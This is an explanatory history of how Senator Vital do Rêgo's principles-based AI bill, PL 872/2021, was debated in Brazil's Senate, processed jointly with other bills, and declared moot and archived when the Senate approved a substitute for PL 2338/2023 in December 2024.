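# How Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's AI bill, PL 872/2021, was absorbed into Brazil's PL 2338/2023

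## What PL 872/2021 proposed and why it was not voted on in 2021

PL 872/2021 was a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) on the use of artificial intelligence that Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo filed in Brazil's Federal Senate in March 2021. Nearly all of its six articles set out general principles and guidelines. The Senate never voted on it. On 10 December 2024, senators approved a much longer AI bill, a rewritten version of Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's PL 2338/2023, and archived PL 872/2021 the same day. The approved text includes some of the earlier bill's ideas.

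This history uses four terms of Senate procedure. The rapporteur (*relator*) is the legislator who reports on a bill, recommends how to vote on it and may write a new text for it. A new text that replaces the whole bill is a substitute (*substitutivo*), which formally counts as an amendment. Joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*) is an order to examine and decide bills on related subjects together. A bill becomes prejudiced (*prejudicada*) when another decision makes a separate vote on it unnecessary. The bill is then archived, but the term implies no judgement on its merits.

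Vital do Rêgo represented the north-eastern state of Paraíba for the MDB, a large centrist party, and was the Senate's vice-president in 2021.

### The six articles

*Projeto de Lei N° 872, de 2021* (Vital do Rêgo, 2021) sets out its substance in articles 2 to 5, each of which is a list. Article 1 states only that the law deals with the use of AI in Brazil, and article 6 brings it into force on publication.

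Article 2 lists four foundations: respect for ethics, human rights, democratic values and diversity; protection of privacy and personal data; transparency, reliability and security of systems; and guaranteed human intervention "whenever necessary". Article 3 lists three objectives: inclusive growth and sustainable development; research, innovation and entrepreneurship; and better and more efficient services for the population.

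Article 4 comes closest to a set of rules. Under it, "artificial intelligence solutions" must:

- respect people's autonomy;
- be compatible with social and cultural diversity, and not restrict personal choices of lifestyle;
- preserve the bonds of solidarity between peoples and generations;
- be open to democratic scrutiny, and allow debate and control by the population;
- contain safety and protection tools that permit human intervention;
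- provide traceable decisions without discriminatory or prejudiced bias;
- follow governance standards that ensure continuous management and mitigation of the technology's potential risks.

Article 5 sets seven guidelines for the role of government in developing AI, from the federal Union down to the municipalities. Governments should promote digital education, create policies to train workers in information technology and AI, and ensure that AI is adopted gradually. They should also encourage public and private investment in research in Brazil, foster cooperation between public bodies, industry and research centres, and offer tax incentives to companies that invest in research and innovation. The seventh guideline, AI training for technology professionals, largely repeats the second.

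Article 4 places its requirements on the AI solution itself, leaving open whether the developer, the seller or the user has to make a decision traceable. The bill does not define artificial intelligence, create a regulator, set penalties, establish risk classes or assign liability for damage. It mentions risk only once, in the last item of article 4, as something that every system has to manage. All seven requirements apply equally to a film recommender and to a system that recommends medical procedures. PL 872/2021 is therefore a principles-based bill, meaning that it states values and guidelines without assigning specific duties or providing a means of enforcing them.

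### The declared sources

The justification that Vital do Rêgo attached to the bill is less than a page long and starts with economics. It cites research by the consultancy Accenture, according to which AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise productivity by up to 40%, but doesn't give the research's title or specify which countries the figures cover. The forecasts support the tax incentives and training in article 5 but hardly justify the requirements in article 4.

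Vital do Rêgo relied on foreign models for the ethical part of the bill. The stated purpose was to bring into Brazilian law the ethical frameworks and guidelines already in use around the world, and the justification singles out the Montreal Declaration and the recommendations of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The Montreal Declaration is a set of principles for responsible AI that grew out of a public consultation led by the Université de Montréal. Brazil's federal government had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019. The items in article 4 on lifestyle choices, solidarity between generations and democratic scrutiny closely follow principles of the Montreal Declaration, while "inclusive growth" and "sustainable development" are OECD phrases. Anyone else who drafted an AI law from the same two documents would have used similar language, so a resemblance between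 PL 872/2021 and a later text is weak evidence that one came from the other.

### From publication to withdrawal

The Senate published the bill on 12 March 2021. The next entries in the bill's official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021), date from 25 May, when it went onto the agenda for the next day's plenary session with Senator Eduardo Gomes (MDB, Tocantins) as rapporteur. Under the Senate's pandemic rules for remote sittings, the bill went straight to the plenary without committee review.

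Because the bill was listed so quickly, amendments arrived in a rush. Eight senators filed 17, on matters from job protection to civil liability, and all reached the plenary on 26 May, before the 2 p.m. deadline for a session that opened at 4 p.m. Senator Weverton filed six of them.

On 25 May Senator Styvenson Valentim (Podemos, Rio Grande do Norte) asked for PL 872/2021 to be processed jointly with a competing bill, his own earlier PL 5051/2019, which Gomes later summarised as establishing principles for the use of AI in Brazil. The presidency did not grant the request until February 2022. A third bill, PL 21/2020, by the federal deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. It set out foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and applying AI.

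Near the start of the sitting, Gomes asked for PL 872/2021 to be withdrawn. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *55ª Sessão Deliberativa Remota* (2021), he said that the bill had attracted valuable contributions and that he had still been receiving suggestions, and word of similar bills, the day before. He wanted time to meet interested organisations and to work out with the author "the best report possible". Pacheco, who was presiding as Senate president and would file PL 2338/2023 two years later, granted the request immediately. Gomes voiced no objection to the bill and said the aim was to approve it. Senator Izalci Lucas, who headed the parliamentary front for science and technology, then said that he had already drafted a request for a special debate on it.

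Gomes and 22 other senators signed such a request. They included members of the left-wing Workers' Party and Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of then-President Jair Bolsonaro. The plenary approved the request on 27 May, though the log entry for the approval misprints the bill's number as 871.

### The debate of 16 July

The thematic debate (a Senate sitting for discussion without a vote) lasted just over four hours. Twelve guests from government, industry, data protection and academia had five minutes each. According to the transcript (Senado Federal, *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2021), Senator Eduardo Girão, who chaired, opened by saying that the Senate was holding the debate because the amendments had widened the bill considerably.

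Neither Vital do Rêgo nor Gomes spoke, but Gomes sent in three questions, which Girão read out. The first was why a law on AI was necessary and what risks it should address. Luis Felipe Monteiro, the federal government's secretary for digital government, replied that the greatest risk then was that Brazil would obstruct the technology. The second was whether it made sense to legislate while the general data protection law, in force for less than a year, still lacked most of its regulations. Marcio Migon, coordinator of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, thought the simple answer was "no". The third was what legal structures Congress should consider. Sergio Paulo Gallindo of Brasscom, an association of technology companies, answered that advanced countries put the promotion of technology ahead of its regulation. His answer was selective, since the European Commission had proposed an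 AI regulation that April, as several guests pointed out.

Most of the guests called the initiative welcome or worthy. Henrique Miguel of the science ministry called a legal framework fundamental to the national AI strategy the ministry had published in April. The detailed criticism came from two sides.

Some guests found the bill too weak. Fabricio da Mota Alves, the Senate's representative on the national data protection council, thought general principles were a sensible way to open a discussion but insufficient as regulation. He wanted accountability for those who develop and use AI, records that an inspector could check, and a body able to impose penalties, and he suggested that the existing data protection authority could be that body. Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, correctly observed that the bill had no fines for non-compliance and did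 not settle who would inspect or how. She also noted that the European proposal ran to 108 pages, PL 21/2020 to seven and PL 872/2021 to four, though page counts are a crude measure. When a member of the public asked which of the two Brazilian bills was better, Kaufman answered that they shared the same defects. Two months later, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) similarly criticised PL 21/2020 as too reliant on principles to have the coercive force that a statute needs.

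Others worried that the bill would be too restrictive. Jackline Conca, an innovation official at the economy ministry, asked whether it made sense to demand "democratic scrutiny" of an algorithm that controls sensors in a factory. She said that phrases such as "gradual adoption" and "autonomy" were too unclear to comply with, and noted that the bill did not distinguish between citizens, companies and public bodies as users. Loren Spíndola of the software companies' association Abes argued that gradual adoption without any criteria would slow down even mature and reliable products. Kaufman objected that developers can reduce bias with current methods but cannot eliminate it, whereas article 4 requires decisions without it.

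Some of the objections did not apply to the bill itself, which guaranteed human intervention only "whenever necessary" and required tools that would permit it. Spíndola warned against human supervision of every application, giving the example of a pacemaker that must wait for a doctor's confirmation before acting. Rafael Krug of Fenainfo, a federation of IT companies, predicted a traffic officer at every automated traffic light, though he was mainly criticizing Valentim's amendment, number 17.

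The two complaints are compatible because Article 4 applied without exception but was vague about what it required, so it could alarm manufacturers and still give inspectors nothing to enforce. A law that sorted AI systems by risk could be strict and specific about dangerous uses and leave the rest largely alone. Conca, Spíndola, Migon and Kaufman all asked for this, as did Waldemar Ortunho, head of the data protection authority, who also wanted a regulator or supervisor. Conca contrasted predictive maintenance on a factory floor with facial recognition in policing. Critics who otherwise disagreed about how much regulation Brazil needed therefore supported a risk-based law nearly two years before PL 2338/2023 existed.

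There was less support for general principles as the final form of the law. Igor Luna Louro of the Brazilian Chamber of the Digital Economy did favour a law of general guidelines, with the details left to sector regulators such as the civil aviation agency. He called this a "bridge" regulation, open to later revision. Senator Esperidião Amin similarly asked for the law itself to require periodic review.

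The guests and senators largely agreed that the bill should not be rushed. Girão suggested at one point that a decision might come in the second half of the year. When Kaufman called that far too hasty, Girão backed down and said he was a layman in the subject. Izalci Lucas said the bill should not be approved that year, "perhaps not even next year". Spíndola advised the rapporteur to consider a substitute bill written with broad public participation.

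The Senate's log records only one more initiative on the bill in 2021. On 13 October, Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked the Senate to send PL 872/2021 to its science and technology committee, which would have given the bill the committee examination it had skipped in May. Two days later the bill was waiting for the plenary to put that request on its agenda, and the log shows nothing further until February 2022.

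## How the earlier bills were joined and PL 2338/2023 became the main text

On 3 February 2022 the Senate presidency acted on Styvenson Valentim's May 2021 request to process PL 872/2021 jointly with his own PL 5051/2019. It ordered joint processing under article 48, paragraph 1, of the Senate's rules, which covers bills on related subjects, and added PL 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies had since approved and sent to the Senate. A parliamentary front for entrepreneurship had urged the Senate in November 2021 to take up and pass PL 21/2020.

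The order left the three texts separate, and PL 872/2021 kept its own number and author, but the Senate would normally pass only one of the three bills. According to the official log of Vital do Rêgo's bill, all three went back to the Senate's general secretariat and still had no committee to examine them.

### The jurists' commission

Two weeks later, on 17 February, Rodrigo Pacheco signed an act creating a commission of legal experts (CJSUBIA). Its mandate was to help draft a substitute for PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021, so at this stage the plan was still to rewrite the existing bills.

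Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília and the private law school IDP, was its rapporteur. At least two members had links to earlier criticism of principles-based bills. Fabrício da Mota Alves had spoken at the July 2021 debate, and Bruno Bioni was the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil.

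The commission first met on 30 March 2022 and had 120 days to finish its work. In July, Pacheco extended the deadline by another 120 days. The commission held four public hearings in April and May, with twelve panels, more than 50 speakers and more than 30 hours of presentations. Dora Kaufman, Loren Spíndola and Sergio Paulo Gallindo, all guests at the 2021 debate on PL 872/2021, spoke again. An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June. According to the commission's official record, Senado Federal (2022), the commission approved its final report on 1 December and delivered it to Pacheco on 6 December. On 8 December the Senate sent the report for publication and attached it to the files of the three bills.

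The Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) is about 900 pages long, but the draft law takes up fewer than 45 of them. The annexes run from page 338 to the end and mostly contain written submissions and extracts from the hearings and the seminar. The report also includes a survey of AI regulators in 31 OECD countries.

The covering letter names PL 872/2021 as one of the three bills that the draft would replace. It does not discuss what any of them proposed, so it neither credits PL 872/2021 with particular ideas nor explains why others were discarded. It describes the draft as an attempt to combine a risk-based approach with a rights-based one. Everyone affected by an AI system would have basic rights, such as the right to information, and the duties on suppliers and operators would grow with the system's possible effects. The letter also says that the draft is not a "legal transplant"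 of foreign rules, and points to its provisions on racism and other structural inequalities in Brazil.

The draft has 45 articles in nine chapters. It defines AI, assigns duties to suppliers and operators, sets rules on civil liability and provides for a supervisory authority that can impose fines of up to R$50 million per infraction. Critics had said that PL 872/2021 lacked liability rules and a supervisory authority.

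### Criticism of the three bills

Although the mandate covered three bills, some contributors to the commission had mainly PL 21/2020 in mind. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) presents the research institute IRIS's contribution as part of Congress's consideration of that bill alone. This focus is unsurprising, since PL 21/2020 was the only one of the three that either house had passed.

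One submission, the lawyer De Conti's *Parecer sobre a Normatização de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil* (2022), did go through PL 872/2021 article by article. In this opinion, emailed to the commission in June 2022, he criticised all three bills for restating values that the constitution and other laws already protect. He argued that such repetition trivialises the values, and that an ordinary statute should give specific commands with little room for interpretation.

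De Conti thought the items in article 2 of PL 872/2021 on transparent, reliable and secure systems and on human intervention were very important. He found the phrase "whenever necessary" interesting because it would allow AI to operate without needless intervention. He also doubted that a human in control guarantees safety. He was more critical of article 4, reading its requirements as a sign that algorithms people do not know about were already guiding their choices and that private owners were keeping the code closed to public scrutiny. He thought these problems would be less serious if people obeyed the existing law, so restating norms that they already ignored was not the best solution.

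De Conti's is one lawyer's opinion among written submissions that fill about 300 pages of the report, and there is no sign that it in particular shaped the draft. He wanted the law to treat an AI system as a legal person with its own capital for paying damages, whereas the draft makes the supplier or operator liable however autonomous the system is. His complaint about vagueness does match what Mota Alves and Kaufman had said in 2021, so the jurists had heard it from several people.

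### From draft substitute to new bill

Only a legislator can amend a bill, so the jurists could write a substitute but not present it. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, was the natural person to do so, but his term ended with the legislature on 21 December 2022, thirteen days after the report was added to the file. PL 872/2021 carried over to the new legislature under article 332 of the Senate's rules. On 16 February 2023 the three bills, now without a rapporteur, went back to the general secretariat to await further orders.

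On 13 February, the software companies' association Abes and another organisation asked the Senate not to vote on the jurists' report before a broad public consultation. Abes sent detailed comments on the report in March.

On 3 May 2023, Pacheco instead filed a new bill based on the draft, PL 2338/2023. If a rapporteur had presented the draft as a substitute for the older bills, one of them would have advanced under its own number with the jurists' text. In principle, that could have been PL 872/2021. Because the draft now had its own number and author, the Senate no longer needed to use an older bill to advance it.

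The new filing also affected which house would have the final say. Under article 65 of the constitution, the second house reviews a bill and returns it to the first if it makes amendments. The Chamber would therefore have had the final say on a substitute for PL 21/2020, which had started there. PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate, so the Senate would have the final say on any changes the Chamber made. The bill's log shows that the Senate eventually sent it to the Chamber for review under the same article (Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023)). We can only guess whether Pacheco had this advantage in mind.

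Accounts differ on whether Pacheco took over the jurists' text "in large measure" or "in full". The evidence suggests he took it over in full or nearly in full. Both texts have 45 articles. Article 1 of Pacheco (2023), *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, begins with the same words as the jurists' article 1, from the "general rules of national character" to the aim of protecting fundamental rights. A Senate work plan from September 2023 summarises his bill in the same order as the chapters of the jurists' draft, from principles and rights to the supervisory authority. IDP's *Draft bill introduced to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2023) calls the bill the result of the commission's work, though IDP employed the commission's rapporteur and had some interest in claiming credit.

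Given these similarities, a major departure from the jurists' draft seems unlikely, although the wording within the articles may have changed and the work plan describes the bill only as "based on" their proposal. Anything PL 2338/2023 had taken from PL 872/2021 when Pacheco filed it therefore probably came through the jurists.

### The orders of 2023 and 2024

For three months Pacheco's bill, PL 2338/2023, and PL 872/2021 were separate proceedings. On 13 July 2023 Senator Jorge Kajuru asked the Senate to join PL 5691/2019, a bill for a national AI policy, to both PL 2338/2023 and the group that included PL 872/2021. In June 2022 Senator Carlos Portinho had asked only to join PL 5691/2019 to the three older bills, but his request lapsed with the legislature. The presidency granted Kajuru's request in August and added PL 3592/2023, which he had not named. All the later orders are based on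 the same provision as the first, article 48, paragraph 1.

| Date of order | Request granted | Change | Bills in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 February 2022 | Valentim's | PL 872/2021, PL 5051/2019 and PL 21/2020 joined | 3 |
| 16 August 2023 | Kajuru's | PL 5691/2019, PL 2338/2023 and PL 3592/2023 added | 6 |
| 21 February 2024 | None cited | PLs 145, 146, 210 and 266/2024 added | 10 |
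| 26 June 2024 | Chico Rodrigues's | PLs 145 and 146/2024 detached | 8 |

The August order sent PL 872/2021 to the temporary AI commission (CTIA), more than two years after the bill had gone straight to the plenary. The Senate had created the CTIA, a committee of senators, the day before at Pacheco's request. The same order declared moot a pending request to consult the science and technology committee.

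The February 2024 order added a second bill by Vital do Rêgo, PL 266/2024, to the group that included Pacheco's. In his report that year, Gomes described it as dealing with the use of AI to assist doctors, lawyers and judges.

A bill could still be removed from the group in June. On 7 June, and again on 18 June, Gomes, once more the rapporteur, recommended approving PL 2338/2023 and declaring all the others moot, including PL 145/2024 and PL 146/2024. Senator Chico Rodrigues asked for those two to proceed separately, and the presidency agreed on 26 June, so they were no longer in the group when the Senate archived the rest in December. The log of PL 872/2021 contains no similar request, although Vital do Rêgo was a full member of the temporary AI commission and could follow its work closely. He seems to have accepted that his bill would be decided with the others.

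Seven bills remained in joint processing with PL 2338/2023. Correio Braziliense (2025) probably took its figure from them when it wrote that the text had arisen from the jurists' draft and "incorporated" passages from seven other proposals. Joint processing alone does not show that any passages were incorporated, because it does not require the Senate to use the bills' wording.

### Why the newer bill led

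Article 260 of the Senate's rules generally puts a bill from the Chamber ahead of Senate bills, and an older bill ahead of a newer one. Both criteria were against Pacheco's bill, PL 2338/2023. PL 21/2020 came from the Chamber, and PL 5051/2019 was the oldest bill in the group. A strict application of the rule would have put PL 872/2021 ahead of Pacheco's bill but not first, since it came from the Senate and two of the other Senate bills dated from 2019.

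PL 2338/2023 became the main text because of how the temporary AI commission organised its work, in which Pacheco had a large part. The joining orders did not choose a lead bill, and those of 2023 and 2024 list the bills by year, with PL 2338/2023 fifth. Pacheco's request for the commission, reproduced in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), defined its task as examining the bills "concerning" the jurists' final report. He listed five of them, with PL 872/2021 fourth and his own last, and asked for them to be examined and consolidated "as far as possible".

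The committee's proposed work plan, dated September 2023, went further, calling PL 2338/2023 the most mature legislative proposal on the subject so far and summarising only that bill. It proposed to begin with the material the jurists had produced. PL 872/2021 appears in the plan once, among the bills the jurists had analysed before holding their hearings. This at least officially supports the idea that they had considered it, though the plan does not specify what they took from it.

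Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the agenda for 12 June, lists PL 2338/2023 as the main item, with PL 21/2020, PL 872/2021 and PL 5051/2019 beneath it as bills in joint processing. This new order matched the recommendation Gomes had submitted five days earlier, which favoured Pacheco's bill. Precedence under article 260 does not oblige a rapporteur to recommend the bill that comes first.

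## The temporary AI commission, the Senate vote and the archiving of PL 872/2021

The temporary AI commission (CTIA) had 13 full members and 13 alternates. On 17 August 2023, the day after the commission received PL 872/2021, its members elected Carlos Viana (Podemos, Minas Gerais) as chair and Marcos Pontes (Liberal Party, São Paulo) as vice-chair. Viana chose Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes had held the same role for PL 872/2021 in 2021 and had since moved from the MDB to the Liberal Party.

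Vital do Rêgo and Styvenson Valentim, the author of two of the older bills, were full members of the commission, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for 2 July 2024. Senators eventually filed 243 amendments to PL 2338/2023. Vital do Rêgo was not the first author of any of them, according to the log of his own bill. He co-signed one, number 243, on children and adolescents, which Senator Rogério Carvalho filed with 13 colleagues on the day of the final vote. Vital do Rêgo may have had more influence in private, since Viana reported talking to the senators one by one.

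The July agenda wrongly names Pacheco as the author of all eight bills, including PL 872/2021, and the minutes of the committee's final vote repeat the mistake. Gomes's report, attached to the same agenda, names the correct authors.

### The hearings

The CTIA held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. The first covered the jurists' final report, and its five speakers included Laura Schertel Mendes, Fabrício da Mota Alves and Bruno Bioni. Later hearings covered universities, health, foreign models of regulation, jobs, elections, cybercrime and the use of AI in particular industries. The topics on 26 October included both a principles-based approach and risk-based regulation. Loren Spíndola and Dora Kaufman, who had criticised PL 872/2021 in 2021, both spoke again.

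Gomes later wrote that the CTIA had heard 83 speakers in 14 sessions. He seems to have counted every meeting up to then, because only ten of the first 14 were hearings, and the log lists about 70 speakers.

In April 2024 Gomes showed the members a preliminary text, according to Senado Federal's minutes. On 11 June the plenary held a thematic debate that Gomes and other senators had requested (Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024)).

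The CTIA held four more hearings after he submitted his report in June, with the declared purpose of informing the examination of PL 2338/2023. The speakers on 1 July, when the topic was how to classify risks, came mainly from business and included the software companies' association Abes and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). The next day's speakers were more mixed, with the trade union confederation CUT, Reporters Without Borders and the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede alongside telecommunications companies. On 3 July the CTIA heard from banks, Google and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. The last hearing, on 4 September, was about self-regulation and good practice.

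### Why Gomes built on PL 2338/2023

Gomes gave his reasons in the report of 18 June 2024. He considered PL 2338/2023 the broadest of the bills because it combined general principles with specific, practical rules. He saw PL 872/2021, PL 21/2020, PL 5051/2019, PL 5691/2019 and PL 210/2024 as essentially statements of principle. He thought PL 2338/2023 already covered them in general terms, despite some different legislative choices, and sought to put their principles into practice.

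Gomes put Vital do Rêgo's other bill, PL 266/2024, in a different group. Like the bills on images of dead people, deceptive advertising and crimes against honour, it set specific rules on a narrow subject that PL 2338/2023 did not cover. Gomes thought these subjects had merit and should go into the new text.

He proposed a consolidated substitute based on PL 2338/2023, with additions from the other bills and their amendments "whenever possible". The other bills would then become moot. He found that the bills largely agreed that AI should be transparent, safe, reliable, ethical and free of discriminatory bias, and should respect human rights and democratic values. He wrote that the substitute therefore covered the principles of PL 872/2021 and similar bills.

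This is the clearest official statement that the Senate absorbed PL 872/2021, but it is about a group of similar bills. Gomes did not credit PL 872/2021 with any of the shared principles. He also observed that article 4 of PL 872/2021 has a similar structure to article 4 of PL 5691/2019, Valentim's older bill on a national AI policy. Both bills call for respect for autonomy, openness to democratic scrutiny and compatibility with social and cultural diversity, so even the most distinctive part of PL 872/2021 was not unique to it.

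The substitute kept the structure of Pacheco's bill. It prohibits systems of excessive risk, allows high-risk systems under stricter duties, and imposes lighter duties on the rest. It also creates a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), in which the data protection authority coordinates sectoral regulators.

### Six versions of the report

Gomes submitted his first report on 7 June 2024 and revised it five times. In every version he recommended approving PL 2338/2023 and declaring PL 872/2021 moot (*prejudicado*). The table shows how many amendments to PL 2338/2023 he proposed to accept.

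| Version | Accepted in full | Accepted in part | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 June | 1 | 3 | Meeting of 12 June cancelled |
| 18 June | 16 | 13 | Senators obtained time to study the text |
| 4 July | 21 | 20 | Vote planned for 9 July postponed |
| 28 November | 26 | 29 | New vote set for 3 December |
| 3 December | 26 | 57 | Meeting moved to 5 December |
| 5 December | 27 | 57 | Committee approved the report |

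Gomes submitted two texts on 28 November, and the figures are for the one he read out. The December lists include amendment 183 under both headings; this report counts it as accepted in full.

The number of partially accepted amendments rose from 29 to 57 within five days, but Gomes conceded less than that increase suggests. He explained on 5 December that earlier versions already included some amendments without acknowledgment, and that he was correcting the omission.

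### The July postponement and the objections

The committee was due to vote on 9 July 2024, five days after Gomes read out the third version. Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party senator from Rondônia, filed two requests that day, to postpone the discussion and to postpone the vote. The committee postponed the matter at that meeting (Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024)). Apart from the September hearing, it did not return to the bill until 28 November, when Viana declared both requests moot.

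Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, attributed a failed attempt at a committee vote to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to resistance from the right and far right. It also named Google and Meta among the opponents. Lobbying was probably not the only cause of the long gap after July, since Gomes had also been away. When the committee resumed, Viana welcomed him back after "four, almost five months" of leave and absence.

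The critics set out what they wanted in more detail in their amendments. Izalci Lucas proposed limiting the entire law to high-risk systems and, in another amendment, deleting the list of such systems. Laércio Oliveira and Mecias de Jesus wanted to make developers alone responsible for algorithmic impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people's rights. They argued that developers understand the risks best. They also filed matching amendments to prevent double penalties under the AI law and existing data protection or consumer law. Before the December vote, Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho again filed amendments on the same points. The similar proposals may well have had a common source outside the Senate, though the amendments alone cannot prove it.

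Gomes's report also cites Brazil's federal audit court, which had warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation and recommended flexible rules.

Gomes accepted some of the critics' demands. He made the preliminary risk assessment a recommended practice instead of a compulsory one, and removed what he called excessive requirements for impact assessments. But he refused to close the list of high-risk systems, arguing that a fixed list would go out of date and give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky uses were not on it. Regulators would be able to add new uses if they gave reasons. He also rejected an amendment to give business confederations seats in the SIA, saying the body's purpose was to coordinate public bodies.

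On the other side, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed the text of 28 November. The organisation, whose founding director, Bioni, had been one of the jurists, called the pressure from powerful industry sectors extremely worrying. It thought the text sought a balance between innovation and rights and kept the risk-based approach. But it regretted what the text had lost for workers, who are promised protection from automation by the constitution. The statement is dated 3 December, so it does not show what the organisation thought of the cuts Gomes made that week.

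### The deal of 5 December

The committee approved the report on 5 December in a meeting that lasted 78 minutes. The vote was symbolic, a procedure in which the chair asks those in favour to stay as they are and individual votes are not recorded. According to Brasil de Fato, this was possible because the government and the opposition had reached a deal. Their dispute was over passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation.

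In the transcript, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Gomes listed three removals on this subject:

- AI systems used in internet applications were no longer on the high-risk list.
- Regulators could no longer add systems to that list because of risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism.
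- Article 31, which linked generative AI to information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information, was gone.

He said the entry on internet applications had been too generic and that the law must never restrict freedom of expression. A new article 77 guards against interpretations that would restrict it. The amendments behind the first two removals already appear as accepted in the version of 3 December, two days before the vote, whereas the one behind article 77 appears only on 5 December.

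Gomes still included information integrity as a principle, for which Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, praised him at the same meeting. Gomes also kept a related passage on the reporting of serious incidents. The deal thus mainly removed specific rules and left a more general commitment, closer to how PL 872/2021 had been written.

Gomes also adjusted the copyright rules and added an explicit ban on systems intended to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. Article 78 now requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating, much as Esperidião Amin had asked in the 2021 debate on PL 872/2021.

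Some government supporters were not fully satisfied. Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party wanted a right to human review when an algorithm hires or dismisses someone, but he asked the committee to approve the report as it stood. He also called the disagreement over information integrity artificial. Gomes thanked the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the cultural sector and Coalizão Direitos na Rede for their support. He said the CNI had indicated "convergence" with the text and made recommendations, so the confederation had at least softened its opposition. Rodrigues read out names from a letter of support signed by artists including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque, who wanted the copyright protections.

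Vital do Rêgo was absent. The committee therefore recommended declaring his two bills prejudiced without him in the room.

The plenary approved urgency for the bill the same day, but senators asked for more time to read the text and postponed the vote to the following week (Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024)).

### The plenary vote and the archiving

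PL 2338/2023 was one of seven legislative proposals on the Senate's agenda for 10 December 2024 (Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024)). Senators had filed 45 more amendments for the plenary stage, and Amin had withdrawn 14 of them. Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31, including the one on children that Vital do Rêgo had co-signed.

Separate votes on individual amendments could still have changed the result. The Workers' Party requested a vote on the children's amendment, the Liberal Party on an amendment by Carlos Portinho, and the Progressistas on an amendment by Amin. All three requests were withdrawn. Five party and bloc leaders, including Valentim, also asked for another thematic debate, but the Senate voted that day anyway.

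The senators approved the substitute by symbolic vote, as the committee had, with one change of wording in article 44. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* names three senators who spoke against: Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão, who had chaired the 2021 debate. The log of Pacheco's bill lists a fourth, Magno Malta. A substitute also requires a supplementary round of discussion. Nobody proposed an amendment in that round, so the Senate adopted the text definitively without another vote.

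Because the Senate had approved a substitute for PL 2338/2023, it declared seven other bills moot and archived them: PL 5051/2019, PL 5691/2019, PL 21/2020, PL 872/2021, PL 3592/2023, PL 210/2024 and PL 266/2024. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed PL 21/2020. PL 872/2021 and PL 266/2024 were both Vital do Rêgo's bills, and the official page of the second, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 266, de 2024* (2024), gives the same status and date. The archive received the file of PL 872/2021 at 9.52 that evening.

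The substitute also replaced Pacheco's original text, but his bill kept its number and author and went on to the Chamber. PL 872/2021 did not proceed any further.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the vote. The rapporteur there is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Vital do Rêgo's home state of Paraíba. The Chamber postponed the bill in June 2026, and it was still pending on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached to it. PL 872/2021 is not among them, because the Senate archived it. Any of its ideas in the substitute text of PL 2338/2023 could still become law, but the deputies can amend that text.

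## Which ideas of PL 872/2021 are in the text the Senate passed

Most of the values in PL 872/2021 appear in the substitute that the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, mainly in its opening lists of foundations and principles rather than in the provisions that assign duties, create rights and set up enforcement. But nearly all the shared values were already in PL 2338/2023 when Pacheco filed it, so they may not have come from PL 872/2021.

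Gomes presented a nearly final version of the substitute in *Complementação de Voto* on 28 November, and the article numbers below are from that version. He revised it on 3 and 5 December, so some of the wording may have changed before the vote. The law firm Campos Thomaz (2024) published an English copy of what appears to be the approved text. That copy still has twenty foundations, and those on equality, the environment and education match the November version.

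### The risk-based framework

The substitute covers developers, distributors and deployers (*aplicadores*), who use an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit. It exempts private non-commercial use, national defence, and research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real conditions.

The prohibited systems of excessive risk include those that assess people's personality or past behaviour to predict crime. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* also lists autonomous weapons among them.

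The preliminary assessment, in which companies classify a system's risk before putting it on the market, is now optional, but Article 12 of the substitute rewards companies that carry it out. They can, for example, get priority when they apply for a conformity assessment. The authorities can still demand a preliminary assessment, reclassify a system or order a fuller study of its impact.

Gomes rejected an amendment to delete the preliminary assessment because he considered the assessment important for sorting systems by risk. That reason is hard to reconcile with making it optional. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) argued that the assessment should be compulsory. The coalition pointed out that the bill already exempts research and testing, so the duty would not hold back innovation.

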